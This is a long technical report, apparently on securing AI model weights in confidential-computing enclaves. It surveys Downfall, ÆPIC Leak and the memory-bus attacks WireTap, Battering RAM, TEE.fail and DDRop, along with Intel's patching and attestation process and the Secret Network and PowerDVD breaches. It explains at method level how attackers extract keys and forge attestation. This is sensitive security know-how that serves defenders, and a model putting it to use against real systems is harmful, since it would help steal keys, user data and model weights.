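ÆPIC Leak affects laptop and server versions of Ice Lake, and Alder Lake, a later client generation. The researchers found no leak on the older Intel processors, Tiger Lake or AMD processors they tested. They did not test Sapphire Rapids, the Xeon generation after Ice Lake, so owners should look up their server's exact processor model in Intel's list of affected processors.

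### How Downfall reads vector registers

A vector register holds several numbers, up to 64 bytes in total on recent Xeons, and a single instruction can operate on all of them at once. The gather instruction fills such a register with values from scattered places in memory, for example 16 four-byte numbers from 16 different addresses. The processor uses an internal buffer to speed up the gather. In *Downfall*, Moghimi shows that other vector operations use the same buffer and that the two hyperthreads on a core share it.

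Downfall is a transient execution attack and works as follows.

1. The attacker's program makes a slow memory access, which gives the processor more time to work ahead on later instructions.
2. It then executes a gather that can't finish normally, for example because it reads from a forbidden page. Until the processor resolves the problem, it may supply old data from the internal buffer.
3. The attacker recovers this data through cache timing, as in Meltdown.

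Downfall resembles ZombieLoad, but the data comes from a different buffer, which Intel's earlier microcode did not clear. Running VERW and emptying the L1 cache did not stop the leak. Moghimi also found a version that leaked through ordinary, permitted addresses without causing a fault.

A victim only has to use vector registers, not gather itself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *GDS*. Moghimi ran about 15,500 variants of instructions that access memory, and nearly half of them leaked data. Those that leaked included AES instructions and instructions that programs use for fast memory copying. Instructions that restore a program's registers after an interruption also leaked, so even software with no vector code of its own may be exposed. Moghimi told TechTarget that the root cause is memory inside the core that different programs share, and that gather is only the tool for getting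 the data out.

### What Downfall did to ordinary software

Moghimi first measured how fast one program could pass data to another on the same core. The best rate was 5,870 bytes per second, on a Tiger Lake laptop processor. On an Ice Lake server processor, a Xeon Silver 4314, it was 58 bytes per second. He had tuned the code for Tiger Lake and did not investigate the difference, so we can't infer from the lower figure how fast a determined attacker could leak data on a server.

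He then stole AES keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, running in a different virtual machine on the same core. An AES program loads the same round keys repeatedly while the data changes, so the attacker can look for values that recur. Ten seconds of sampling recovered all 100 AES-128 keys he tried and 86 of 100 AES-256 keys on the first run.

Downfall could also reveal data that a program was not written to read. The processor's fast copying instruction fetches up to 128 bytes in advance, even when the copy length is zero. Moghimi added a small module to the Linux kernel. Although the module checked its inputs correctly, he used it to make the kernel fetch data of his choice. He recovered a 238-byte piece of kernel text in 1.37 seconds.

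Another variant, Gather Value Injection, feeds false values to a gather instruction in the victim's code, much as Load Value Injection does with ordinary loads. It leaked 8,734 bytes per second from a test program that Moghimi had designed to be easy to attack.

### What Moghimi showed for SGX

The enclave experiments used a Core i7-8650U, an older Kaby Lake laptop processor, with the latest microcode. Moghimi wrote an enclave that filled its vector registers with known values and stopped it with SGX-Step. He then kept it from advancing, as in the ZombieLoad attack, but did so by making its code page non-executable. Every failed attempt to resume left copies of the registers in the leaking buffer. After each exit, his program used the gather instruction to recover the values.

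Turning hyperthreading off would not have prevented the attack, because the attacking program ran on the same hyperthread as the enclave after the enclave had stopped. Turning it off and applying the microcode updates were supposed to give enclaves on this processor their highest level of protection.

Moghimi used the same method to steal a sealing key from the routine in Intel's developer kit that encrypts data for storage. He stopped the routine just after it loaded the key into a vector register and spent 10 seconds on each of the key's four 4-byte parts. Sometimes an unrelated value leaked more often than the correct one, and he had to run the attack again. He argued that this broke remote attestation, as Foreshadow had, but he did not report extracting an attestation key or forging a quote.

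He did not report an enclave attack on Ice Lake either, but there is indirect evidence that its enclaves were vulnerable. His Ice Lake server leaked data between ordinary programs, and Intel gave SGX customers special instructions for installing the fix and planned an SGX TCB recovery. Intel would have had no reason to take these steps if the flaw did not affect enclaves. An owner should treat unpatched Ice Lake enclaves as broken, although nobody has reported a leak rate for them.

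### What this means for model weights

Neural networks on a CPU rely heavily on vector instructions because each can multiply many weights at once. Moghimi's list of leaking instructions includes multiply-add and dot-product instructions that read from memory, the kind that perform most of a neural network's computation. A dense language model on an affected processor would therefore send nearly all its weights through the leaking buffer for every token it produced.

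Moving the calculations to a graphics processor would not completely solve the problem. If the enclave first decrypts the weights, it will probably use AES instructions, which keep keys and data in vector registers. Copying the decrypted weights elsewhere may expose them again.

Moghimi did not try to extract a model's weights, and doing so would be harder than stealing a key. The attacker can't choose which buffer entry to read, and in most cases can reliably read only four or eight neighbouring bytes at a time. The attacker also can't check a weight the way one can check a key, and a small or common value is hard to distinguish from unrelated data.

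A host attacker could solve part of this problem by stopping the enclave at a known instruction. If he knows the program, he also knows which weights should be in the registers at that point. But at the speed of the sealing-key experiment, he would need 10 seconds to copy two weights of two bytes each. An attacker could certainly go faster, since Moghimi was not trying to copy large amounts of data. As with power analysis, the file key is the better target. Constantin-Sukul, Gammelgaard and colleagues later also used Downfall's technique to go after private keys for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

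### Intel's fix for Downfall and its cost

Moghimi reported Downfall to Intel on 24 August 2022, and Intel asked for secrecy until August 2023. Intel published the advisory, INTEL-SA-00828, 349 days later, on 8 August 2023, and rated the flaw medium severity (6.5). The microcode update stops the gather instruction from passing on data before the processor has confirmed it is valid.

On ordinary machines, the operating system can load this microcode and also turn the protection off to regain speed. Neither is acceptable for SGX, because the operating system may be hostile. Intel therefore told SGX customers to install the microcode in the machine's firmware. According to the Linux documentation, the hardware enforces the protection for enclaves. Bae (2024), an Intel engineer, wrote on the Linux mailing list that the microcode seems to lock the setting when SGX is available.

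The slowdown depends on how often a program uses gather. In *Chips & Salsa Episodes 56 and 57* (2023), Intel wrote that it saw no significant effect on most programs but that scientific computing could slow down. Moghimi (2023) cites an Intel figure of up to 50% for some programs, and his website links to a press report of tests in which performance dropped by up to 39%. Phoronix also expected large slowdowns in programs that use gather in their busiest sections. A language model may lose much less, because dense matrix products mostly read weights in sequence and rarely need gather. The owner should still measure the slowdown with the actual software.

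Intel said that exploiting Downfall outside a laboratory would be complex, because the attacker must share a core with the victim and cannot choose the data. Moghimi, however, said he had built the attack on OpenSSL in two weeks. Intel's objection is weak for enclaves, because the attacker controls the host.

Downfall affects Intel Core processors from Skylake (6th generation) to Tiger Lake (11th), and Moghimi's tests also showed leaks on Cascade Lake and Ice Lake Xeons. Intel says that Alder Lake, Raptor Lake and Sapphire Rapids are unaffected because their design includes protective features. Moghimi thought they were unaffected as a side effect of a major redesign rather than because of a security decision. Sapphire Rapids is the first Xeon generation with Scalable SGX that Downfall does not affect, but it has had other flaws, including one that Intel disclosed in *2024.1 IPU* in March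 2024. That flaw affected SGX and TDX on some 3rd and 4th generation Xeons, which include Ice Lake and Sapphire Rapids.

Intel published its fix for ÆPIC Leak on 9 August 2022 and received the report on Downfall 15 days later. From December 2021 to August 2023, except during those 15 days, an owner who relied on Ice Lake enclaves and installed every update the day it came out would still have been exposed to at least one flaw that Intel knew about and the owner did not.

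### Entries for the record

| Attack and year | What the attacker extracted | Access needed | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors affected; fully patched? | Intel's response; what stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Attestation key; 37.5% of each memory page directly, and some register contents | Host control | No | Ice Lake, including Xeons, and Alder Lake; keys extracted on a Core i5-1035G1; yes | INTEL-SA-00657 (9 August 2022), microcode, new developer kit, TCB recovery planned; attestation was slow to catch up |
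| Downfall (2023) | Chosen data, including a sealing key | Host control for enclaves; user process for ordinary software | No, because interrupting an enclave exposes its vector registers | Skylake to Tiger Lake, including Cascade Lake and Ice Lake Xeons; enclave attack shown only on Kaby Lake; yes | INTEL-SA-00828 (8 August 2023), microcode that restricts gather, TCB recovery planned; programs on these processors still share the buffer |

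## Tapping the memory bus: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop (2025 to 2026)

Intel could address ÆPIC Leak and Downfall with microcode because both leaks came from buffers inside the processor. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that start on the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Microcode can't stop them, because they exploit the way Intel's server chips encrypt memory.

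All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker places between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one changes it. The attacker needs physical access to install the board and control of the host's software to carry out the attack.

### What Intel gave up for larger enclaves

On client processors, SGX kept a counter for each line of protected memory and increased it at every write. It used the counter both to encrypt the line and to compute a check value stored for it. If an attacker put back an old line, its check value no longer matched the counter. To stop the attacker from putting back the old counter too, SGX protected the counters with further counters, forming a tree whose top level stayed inside the chip.

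Scalable SGX can protect about 2,000 times as much memory as client SGX. Each level of the tree multiplies the memory covered by eight, so this growth would have taken four more levels, and a single memory access might have required a value from each. Johnson and colleagues also considered storing more counters on the chip, but that increases coverage only in proportion to the storage. The tree would have slowed language models in particular, because they read so much memory for every token.

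Intel left the tree out of Scalable SGX. TDX, Intel's feature for protecting whole virtual machines, also lacks one. Both encrypt data with AES-XTS. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, this encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

### Three writes to one address

Suppose an enclave writes 7, then 4, then 7 to the same address. The table shows what an attacker might record on the memory bus. The ciphertexts are invented and shortened to four characters.

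| Write | Data | Ciphertext with Scalable SGX | Ciphertext with client SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9F3A | 9F3A |
| 2 | 4 | C21B | 51D0 |
| 3 | 7 | 9F3A | E86C |

With Scalable SGX, the attacker sees that the first and third values are equal, even though he can't decrypt either. If he learns that 9F3A stands for 7 at this address, he can recognise every later 7 there. He can build a dictionary by collecting such pairs. With client SGX, the counter has changed by the third write, so the ciphertext is different and the dictionary is useless.

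The missing counter also lets an attacker bring back old data. After the second write, the address should contain 4. If the attacker restores the old ciphertext 9F3A, a Scalable SGX processor decrypts it to 7 and continues. Freshness is the guarantee that memory returns the last value written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

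Constant-time code doesn't prevent the dictionary attack, because the values it writes to memory still depend on the key, and deterministic encryption shows when those values repeat.

Model weights are much harder to recover this way. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so each block holds eight two-byte weights, and the attacker would need a dictionary entry for that exact combination. The enclave also normally writes the weights to memory once and then only reads them, which is the only case where Johnson and colleagues claimed that the encryption holds against a physical attacker. A passive attacker is therefore better off targeting the keys.

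An earlier attack shows how much the change in encryption matters. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the memory of a machine with the earlier form of SGX. The addresses on the bus were not encrypted, so the researchers obtained a detailed access pattern, a much weaker result than a key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of around $170,000 for the equipment used. Defenders of enclaves could point to such costs to argue that only well-funded laboratories could tap memory.

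### WireTap: an attestation key for under $1,000

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, a passive interposer, from second-hand electronics. It works with DDR4, the type of memory in the first servers with Scalable SGX. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment costs less than $1,000.

The bus normally runs too fast for such old equipment, so the researchers slowed it down. They also flushed the caches, which forced the enclave to use main memory and let them control its progress.

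The WireTap researchers then used a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract the machine's attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that this took about 45 minutes. With the key, they could sign quotes that looked as if they came from a genuine enclave, according to the blog of the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025).

The researchers used forged quotes against Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that rely on SGX to keep their users' data private. Both networks gave them keys that decrypted data across the whole network. An owner who sends a file key to any machine with a valid quote would lose the weights in the same way.

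Intel repaired the flaw behind Foreshadow, but it can't repair the memory encryption that WireTap exploits on these servers.

### Battering RAM: reading and changing enclave memory for $50

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM on 30 September 2025. Their interposer also works only with DDR4, but it is active and costs less than $50. It makes two memory addresses refer to the same location in a memory module, which is called aliasing.

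Aliasing is dangerous because the processor checks access by address, so an attacker who can reach the victim's data through an address of his own passes the checks. The tree in client SGX would have detected any changes made this way. When Intel removed it, Johnson and colleagues had to find other protections. The marker stored with each line of memory detects ordinary software that uses an alias. The team found no hardware check that could detect aliases between two addresses within protected memory while the machine was running, so trusted firmware looks for them once, when the machine starts.

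Battering RAM behaves like a normal connection during that check and creates the aliases afterwards. The attacker can then copy ciphertext out of the victim's memory and put it back later. Scalable SGX encrypts all enclaves with one key, so data written by the victim's enclave can also decrypt correctly for the attacker's own enclave at the same physical address.

According to Keysight, this let the researchers read and write any SGX enclave memory in plaintext. They could therefore copy model weights directly, without first guessing values from a dictionary or stealing a key. An attacker could also change the enclave's running code after the enclave has passed attestation.

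The researchers falsified attestation on servers with SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. They had already attacked AMD's protection in 2024 with BadRAM, which led the chipmakers to release software fixes. Battering RAM works despite those fixes, and KU Leuven says it leaves no trace.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to 3rd generation Xeons with DDR4 memory. Newer Xeons use DDR5, which is faster and has a different command format. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM researchers expected a more advanced interposer could attack DDR5 too, because the underlying weakness remained.

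### TEE.fail: keys from up-to-date DDR5 servers

TEE.fail, the first attack on DDR5, appeared four weeks later, on 28 October 2025. Chuang and colleagues built a passive interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand equipment, again for under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack and notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel.

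The interposer can observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which gives 16 separate channels. Chuang and colleagues therefore worked out how the processor distributes addresses among the modules, then changed the kernel so that the data they wanted passed through the channel they were watching. They also flushed the caches, as in WireTap, and stopped the enclave at the right moments with a technique similar to page-fault tracking.

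The attack targeted the key used to certify a server's attestation keys. A quoting enclave on the server generates its own attestation key, and a second Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, signs that key. Intel issues a certificate for the signing key, which both SGX and TDX depend on. An attacker who steals the signing key can certify attestation keys of his own.

As in CrossTalk, an attacker who learns the random number k used in a signature can calculate the private key. To sign, the enclave multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k. Software often speeds this up by preparing a table of small multiples of the point and processing k a few bits at a time. For example, if k is 27, or 011011 in binary, a program that takes two bits at a time reads 01, 10 and 11, and copies entries 1, 2 and 3 from the table. An attacker who recognises these entries by their ciphertexts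 can reconstruct k as 1 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3 = 27.

Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to steal the key from a machine with Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate". They then used the key to sign SGX and TDX reports for unprotected software, and this works on any processor.

TEE.fail tested the forged reports on live services, including BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect Ethereum transactions. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

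Chuang and colleagues also showed that an attacker doesn't need forged reports. Each enclave in the Secret network uses a private key to receive the network's master key. The researchers read this private key directly from the enclave's memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key. The enclave that receives a file key for model weights also uses a private key, and it may rely on the same kind of code. If so, an attacker could record the encrypted file key on its way to the enclave, extract the private key and use it to decrypt the file key. Checking that the quote came from a particular genuine machine would not prevent this, because the quote would in fact come from that machine.

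Intel says TEE.fail applies to 4th and 5th generation Xeons and to Xeon 6. Together, WireTap and TEE.fail cover the Xeon generations from the first with Scalable SGX through Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but not from someone watching the bus.

### Borrowed attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor

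NVIDIA offers its own protection, called Confidential Computing, for data on its graphics processors. The owner of a model running on such a graphics processor needs to check both that a protected virtual machine controls it and that the graphics processor is genuine and has its protection turned on.

TEE.fail lets an attacker forge the attestation evidence for a virtual machine and pair it with a genuine report from a graphics processor elsewhere. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's reports don't identify the virtual machine using the graphics processor. It lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the products that offer NVIDIA's confidential computing.

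Chuang and colleagues tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. One was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer, while they ran without any protection.

An owner who trusted the two reports would send the file key to an unprotected machine, where the host could copy the weights, even though the attack did not break the graphics processor's encryption. NVIDIA could make this harder by tying each report to one virtual machine. But the owner would still have no reliable evidence about the machine that receives the key, because the TDX report could still be forged.

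### DDRop: making writes disappear

DDR5's new command format makes the aliasing in Battering RAM impractical. De Meulemeester and colleagues, including several members of the Battering RAM team, found another way to exploit the missing freshness guarantee and disclosed it in September 2026. Their interposer, DDRop, makes the memory module reject selected writes as faulty and blocks the error message, so the processor continues as if they had succeeded. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly.

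Intel had considered this kind of attack when it designed Scalable SGX. Johnson and colleagues list attacks that the old memory protection stopped, including one in which software changes a memory module's settings so that writes don't last. Locking the settings prevents software from doing this, but it doesn't stop an attack that uses a circuit board.

The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159 if the attacker builds ten, not counting labour or development. He can install it in minutes, and it runs at the full speed of DDR5, so there is no slowdown to reveal it. He then carries out the attack entirely in software, using his control of the hypervisor and boot firmware. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team is releasing the board designs and attack code, which will save an imitator much of the development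 work.

On TDX, the attack targets page tables. Trusted Intel firmware manages these tables for each protected virtual machine so that the hypervisor can't change them.

1. The attacker starts a protected virtual machine of his own and leaves data of his choice in a part of memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the firmware to use that memory for a new page table. The firmware first fills the table with empty entries.
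3. DDRop drops those writes, so the attacker's data remains and the processor treats it as page-table entries.
4. The entries let the attacker's virtual machine reach any physical address in the server, including the firmware's records about other virtual machines.

These steps work every time. But TDX gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, so the attacker can't read a victim's memory through the new page table. De Meulemeester and colleagues instead changed the victim's debug setting, which normally stops the hypervisor from inspecting it. They couldn't choose the new value, because anything they wrote turned into random data when the processor decrypted it with the victim's key. A random bit is right half the time, so the change takes two attempts on average. Once debug mode was on, the hypervisor could copy the victim's memory unencrypted, including any weights in it. The researchers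 then restored the original data, and the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

The researchers also forged attestation for a virtual machine they controlled. TDX records what a virtual machine contained when it started, much as SGX measures an enclave. Because the attacker's own key applied here, the researchers could replace this launch measurement with a trusted program's. The firmware then produced a valid report for a virtual machine with a backdoor.

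### What cryptographic integrity prevents

By default, TDX uses a mode called logical integrity. Some Xeons also offer cryptographic integrity, which adds a check value, computed with the key, to each line of memory. If someone writes to the line with a different key, the check fails.

This stops DDRop from changing another virtual machine's debug setting and so from copying its memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated both results only in the default mode. The forged launch measurement works in both modes because the attacker writes to their own virtual machine's records with the correct key. Cryptographic integrity doesn't provide freshness either, because an old line still matches its old check value.

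The remaining attack still defeats a model owner whose server releases the file key based on the launch measurement, because the server will send the key to the attacker's virtual machine. A list of approved machines would not catch this, since an approved machine really does sign the report. Cryptographic integrity is still worth requiring because it prevents attackers from using debug mode to copy weights already in a legitimate virtual machine.

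Intel says the mode also adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is available on 5th generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel makes no such claim for passive attacks, which the check can't detect because they don't alter memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list Scalable SGX on DDR5 as affected, but both case studies on their website concern TDX. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

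### Are physical attacks part of the threat model?

Intel called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope, citing the limits that Johnson and colleagues had stated in 2021, and said it did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It said the same about TEE.fail, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not provide mitigations. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

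The researchers answer that vendors and cloud companies say these products protect even against the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways an attacker could get access. A technician or contractor could install the board during a short visit, someone could plant it while the server was in transit, or a government could force the provider to cooperate. KU Leuven's announcement of Battering RAM also mentions maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance.

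Intel disclosed these limits in a paper four years before the attacks, so a careful buyer could have known about them. But the same paper presents SGX as a way to host customers who don't trust the owner of the hardware. SGX protects those customers from a provider's system administrators as long as the processor has no other flaw, but not from an administrator who also has physical access to the servers. One organisation can easily have both administrative and physical access.

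Chuang and colleagues describe the same mismatch in actual deployments. Chipmakers expect data centre operators to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many applications use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, so an attacker can buy a server, tap its memory bus at home and join the network.

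The risk is smaller for a model hosted in a guarded data centre. The attacker has to get past locks and cameras, and installing a board normally means switching the server off, which interrupts whatever is running on it. But the interruption doesn't alert the owner if the attacker installs the board before the owner's enclave or virtual machine starts. The data centre's guards also don't help if the owner accepts a quote signed with a key from another machine.

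The exclusion means there is no fix for a TCB recovery to check, so attestation can still report a server with an interposer as "UpToDate". Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, microcode can't change the memory encryption on current processors. *TEE Anchor* says that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic as of 2026.

Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how the machine is physically protected. Operators can use the certificates Intel issues for each platform to identify the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started verifying where their machines are or accepting only machines on an approved list. With these measures, protection depends on trusting whoever has custody of the server, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

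### Entries for the record

| Attack and year | What the attacker extracted | Access needed | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors affected; fully patched? | Intel's response; what stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Attestation key, in about 45 minutes | Physical and host control; under $1,000 | Yes, on code in Intel's quoting enclave | 3rd generation Xeon with DDR4; no patch can stop it | Out of scope; deterministic encryption remains |
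| Battering RAM (2025) | All memory, which the attacker can also change | Brief physical access and host control; under $50 | No | 3rd generation Xeon with DDR4; worked despite earlier fixes for aliasing | Out of scope; cryptographic integrity helps on newer Xeons |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The key that certifies attestation keys; also chosen private keys | Physical and host control; under $1,000 | Yes, including code in Intel's own enclave | 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 with DDR5; yes, and rated "UpToDate" | Out of scope; NVIDIA reports can still come from another machine |
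| DDRop (2026) | All memory of a TDX virtual machine; forged launch measurements without stealing a key | Minutes of physical access and host control; $159 in parts | No | Shown on TDX with DDR5; yes | Out of scope; cryptographic integrity protects the victim's memory but does not prevent forged measurements |

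## How Intel repairs SGX after a break, and how long it takes

Intel planned no fix for the attacks on the memory bus, but it issued fixes for most of the earlier attacks. A fix helps the owner of the weights only once the host has installed it and the owner's server can tell patched machines from unpatched ones. A typical repair has seven steps.

1. Researchers report the flaw to Intel privately, and Intel works on a fix while enclaves remain exposed. This took 223 days for Foreshadow, 244 for ÆPIC Leak and 349 for Downfall.
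2. Intel publishes an advisory and new microcode, usually on the same day.
3. Motherboard and server makers build the microcode into a new BIOS. They have to test it on each product, because a bad BIOS update can damage the board.
4. Whoever runs the machine installs the new BIOS and restarts.
5. The processor derives new keys, and Intel issues certificates or attestation keys that match the patched state.
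6. Intel publishes new reference data that classes unpatched machines as out of date. This completes Intel's part of the TCB recovery.
7. The relying party, here the owner of the weights, decides which machines to refuse.

Steps 3 and 4 go through the BIOS because a processor loses its microcode when it powers off and has to reload it at every start. An operating system can also load microcode, and Microsoft distributed fixes this way. According to van Schaik and colleagues, Microsoft's updates for six SGX flaws came out between 0 and 83 days after disclosure, three of them within a week.

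Those updates protected the machine but did not restore its attestation status. The microcode carries a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a flaw. The processor can derive keys for its current number and lower ones, but not higher ones, so an unpatched machine can't produce the keys of a patched one. Under EPID, the older attestation scheme, the processor derives these keys before the operating system starts. Microcode loaded later leaves the old number in place, so Intel's service still reports the machine as out of date.

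### What the attestation statuses mean

Intel's names for the statuses have changed over the years. The table gives the current name first and the older one in brackets.

| Status | Meaning | How an owner can misread it |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate (TRUSTED or OK) | The machine has every fix that the verifier's reference data requires | The reference data may be many months old, and the status can't reveal an interposer |
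| ConfigurationNeeded (CONFIGURATION_NEEDED) | The fixes are installed, but a risky setting is on | The setting may be hyperthreading, integrated graphics or the voltage interface, and these carry different risks |
| SWHardeningNeeded (SW_HARDENING_NEEDED) | The enclave's own code needs protection against a flaw | The enclave may already have the protection, or may not |
| OutOfDate (GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE) | The machine lacks a fix for a known flaw | It may look like a routine reminder, although someone may already have stolen the machine's attestation key |

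Combined statuses also exist, such as OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded.

Attestation doesn't always return "UpToDate" for a fully patched machine. On processors affected by ÆPIC Leak, for example, Intel lists "SWHardeningNeeded", or a combined status if hyperthreading is on. An owner who insists on "UpToDate" would refuse these machines even after the repair. If the owner accepts "SWHardeningNeeded" instead, they have to check the enclave's measurement, as with the compiler changes against Load Value Injection.

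An "UpToDate" status also depends on the age of the reference data, because Intel signs several versions that are valid at the same time. According to Beekman's *Act now* (2025), these versions used to be at most six weeks apart, but an outdated version stayed valid for up to six months after the TCB recovery of March 2024, and for 12 months after the one of November 2024. A host could present the old version and put off patching for that long without the owner noticing. Beekman has a commercial interest in the issue because he works for Fortanix, a confidential computing company that raised it with Intel in September 2024, but Intel confirms the 12-month policy. Since April 2025, Intel has also published signed numbers that let a verifier recognise the newest version.

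Intel updates its "early" data on the day of disclosure and its "standard" data 12 months later. A verifier gets the standard data from Intel unless it requests the early data. Intel says it allows such grace periods because an immediate change could shut out a large share of a service's users.

That default is a poor choice for someone guarding model weights, though it may be reasonable for a consumer service. Intel began TCB recoveries in November 2024, May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. Because they come more than once a year, a verifier that keeps the default has been behind on at least one recovery since November 2024. The February 2026 recovery, which concerns only TDX, won't reach the default data until 10 February 2027, according to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*.

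Early data can also be too strict. In 2025, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel's service had required a BIOS update when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. The error began in mid-May and affected only verifiers that used the early data. Intel planned to correct it for the first processors on 8 August.

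### How long the board makers took

Van Schaik and colleagues measured step 3 by downloading every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. They extracted about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix a particular SGX flaw on a particular product. They covered six flaws: those behind Foreshadow, ZombieLoad, CacheOut, CrossTalk and PLATYPUS, and a variant of Spectre.

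HP was the fastest, with half its fixes available within 25 days of a flaw's publication, while Lenovo took 125 days to make half of its fixes available. The median for the six companies was 52 days. For comparison, van Schaik and colleagues cite a study of ordinary software in which 78.8% of flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

The 52-day figure is a rough estimate. It may understate the delay because it excludes products that never received a fix, but manufacturers also sometimes delete old updates, which can make a fix look later than it was. The study couldn't measure how many people installed the updates. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that many consumers never did, since BIOS updates are manual and manufacturers generally recommend them only when necessary.

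### The wait after ÆPIC Leak

A host can't speed up step 6 by patching immediately, because Intel decides when to update its attestation data. Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak on 9 August 2022. Two months later, its attestation service still rated machines with vulnerable microcode "TRUSTED". For machines that used EPID, Intel planned the TCB recovery for 7 March 2023 at the latest, 210 days after disclosure.

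Intel brought the date forward after van Schaik and colleagues reported what they had done with such a machine. The repair reached some processors on 29 November 2022 and several popular servers and desktops in January 2023. Counting from the researchers' private report in December 2021, it took 356 days for the first group and more than a year for the second.

Intel had already postponed enforcing another set of fixes that year. It had planned to require them in attestation from 19 July 2022, but moved the target date to no later than 18 April 2023. It mentioned functional problems on some of the affected products.

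During such a wait, the strictest policy an owner can normally choose, accepting only "TRUSTED" machines, still admits vulnerable ones.

### Secret Network: a vulnerable machine with a good status

Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many independent computers. Most blockchains are public, but Secret runs its programs inside SGX enclaves so that outsiders can't read users' balances and payments. Its tokens were worth about $150 million in October 2022.

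Every enclave on the network held the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which it derived the keys to all users' data. The seed had not changed since the network began using it. When a new machine joined, its enclave generated a key pair and published the public key with an attestation report. The existing enclaves checked the report, encrypted the seed with that public key and sent it to the new enclave.

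Anyone could join. Proposing new blocks required a deposit of at least $35,100, but a machine that only kept a copy of the ledger just had to pass attestation.

Van Schaik and colleagues found that ÆPIC Leak affected the Secret network, though the Secret community had believed it didn't. Secret's documentation required a type of Intel server firmware that none of the processors attacked in the ÆPIC paper supported. The researchers found that the network also accepted machines without this firmware, and that one server processor that supported it, the Rocket Lake Xeon E-2334, was vulnerable. They bought a server with this processor, left the vulnerable microcode in place and registered the server. Intel's service rated it "TRUSTED", and the network sent it the seed.

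The enclave stored the seed on disk, encrypted with an AES key. As in SGAxe, the researchers stopped the enclave just after it had expanded this key into round keys, then read what they could.

ÆPIC Leak can't read the first four bytes of every 16, so the first quarter of each round key was missing. AES computes the second quarter of a round key by XORing its first quarter with the second quarter of the previous round key. Because XOR reverses itself, XORing the second quarters of two successive round keys gives the missing first quarter of the later one. That gave the researchers a complete round key. They didn't know which of the ten rounds it belonged to, so they tried all ten and used the file's authentication code to identify the right result.

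With the seed, they could decrypt any transaction on the network, including old ones. To protect users, they tried this only on their own data (a payment and a digital artwork with a hidden image). They could not steal funds, because Secret doesn't rely on enclaves to prevent theft. But an attacker could have used the seed to reconstruct users' account balances and payment histories.

Secret first revoked its access keys for Intel's attestation service, which stopped all new registrations. Attestation reports contain a group number that indicates the processor type and microcode version. Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, but it helped Secret work out which ones to block. The network later moved to a new version of the blockchain with a new seed. The new seed doesn't protect transactions made under the old one, and van Schaik and colleagues advise treating all of those as exposed.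 In 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the network's keys again through the memory bus.

### PowerDVD: a bad status that the server accepted

Secret relied on an incorrect status, but CyberLink, which makes the film player PowerDVD, received a correct one and still accepted the machine.

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs. An enclave on the user's computer contacted CyberLink's server, passed attestation and received the keys for decrypting discs. The server accepted machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE. If it had required a better status, customers would have had to update their BIOS before they could watch a film, and some older processors could no longer reach "TRUSTED" at all.

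The attack combined this policy with a flaw that had been public since 2018.

1. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor, a Core i7-6820HQ.
2. They wrote a substitute for Intel's quoting enclave, which signed any measurement they chose. It was an ordinary Python script.
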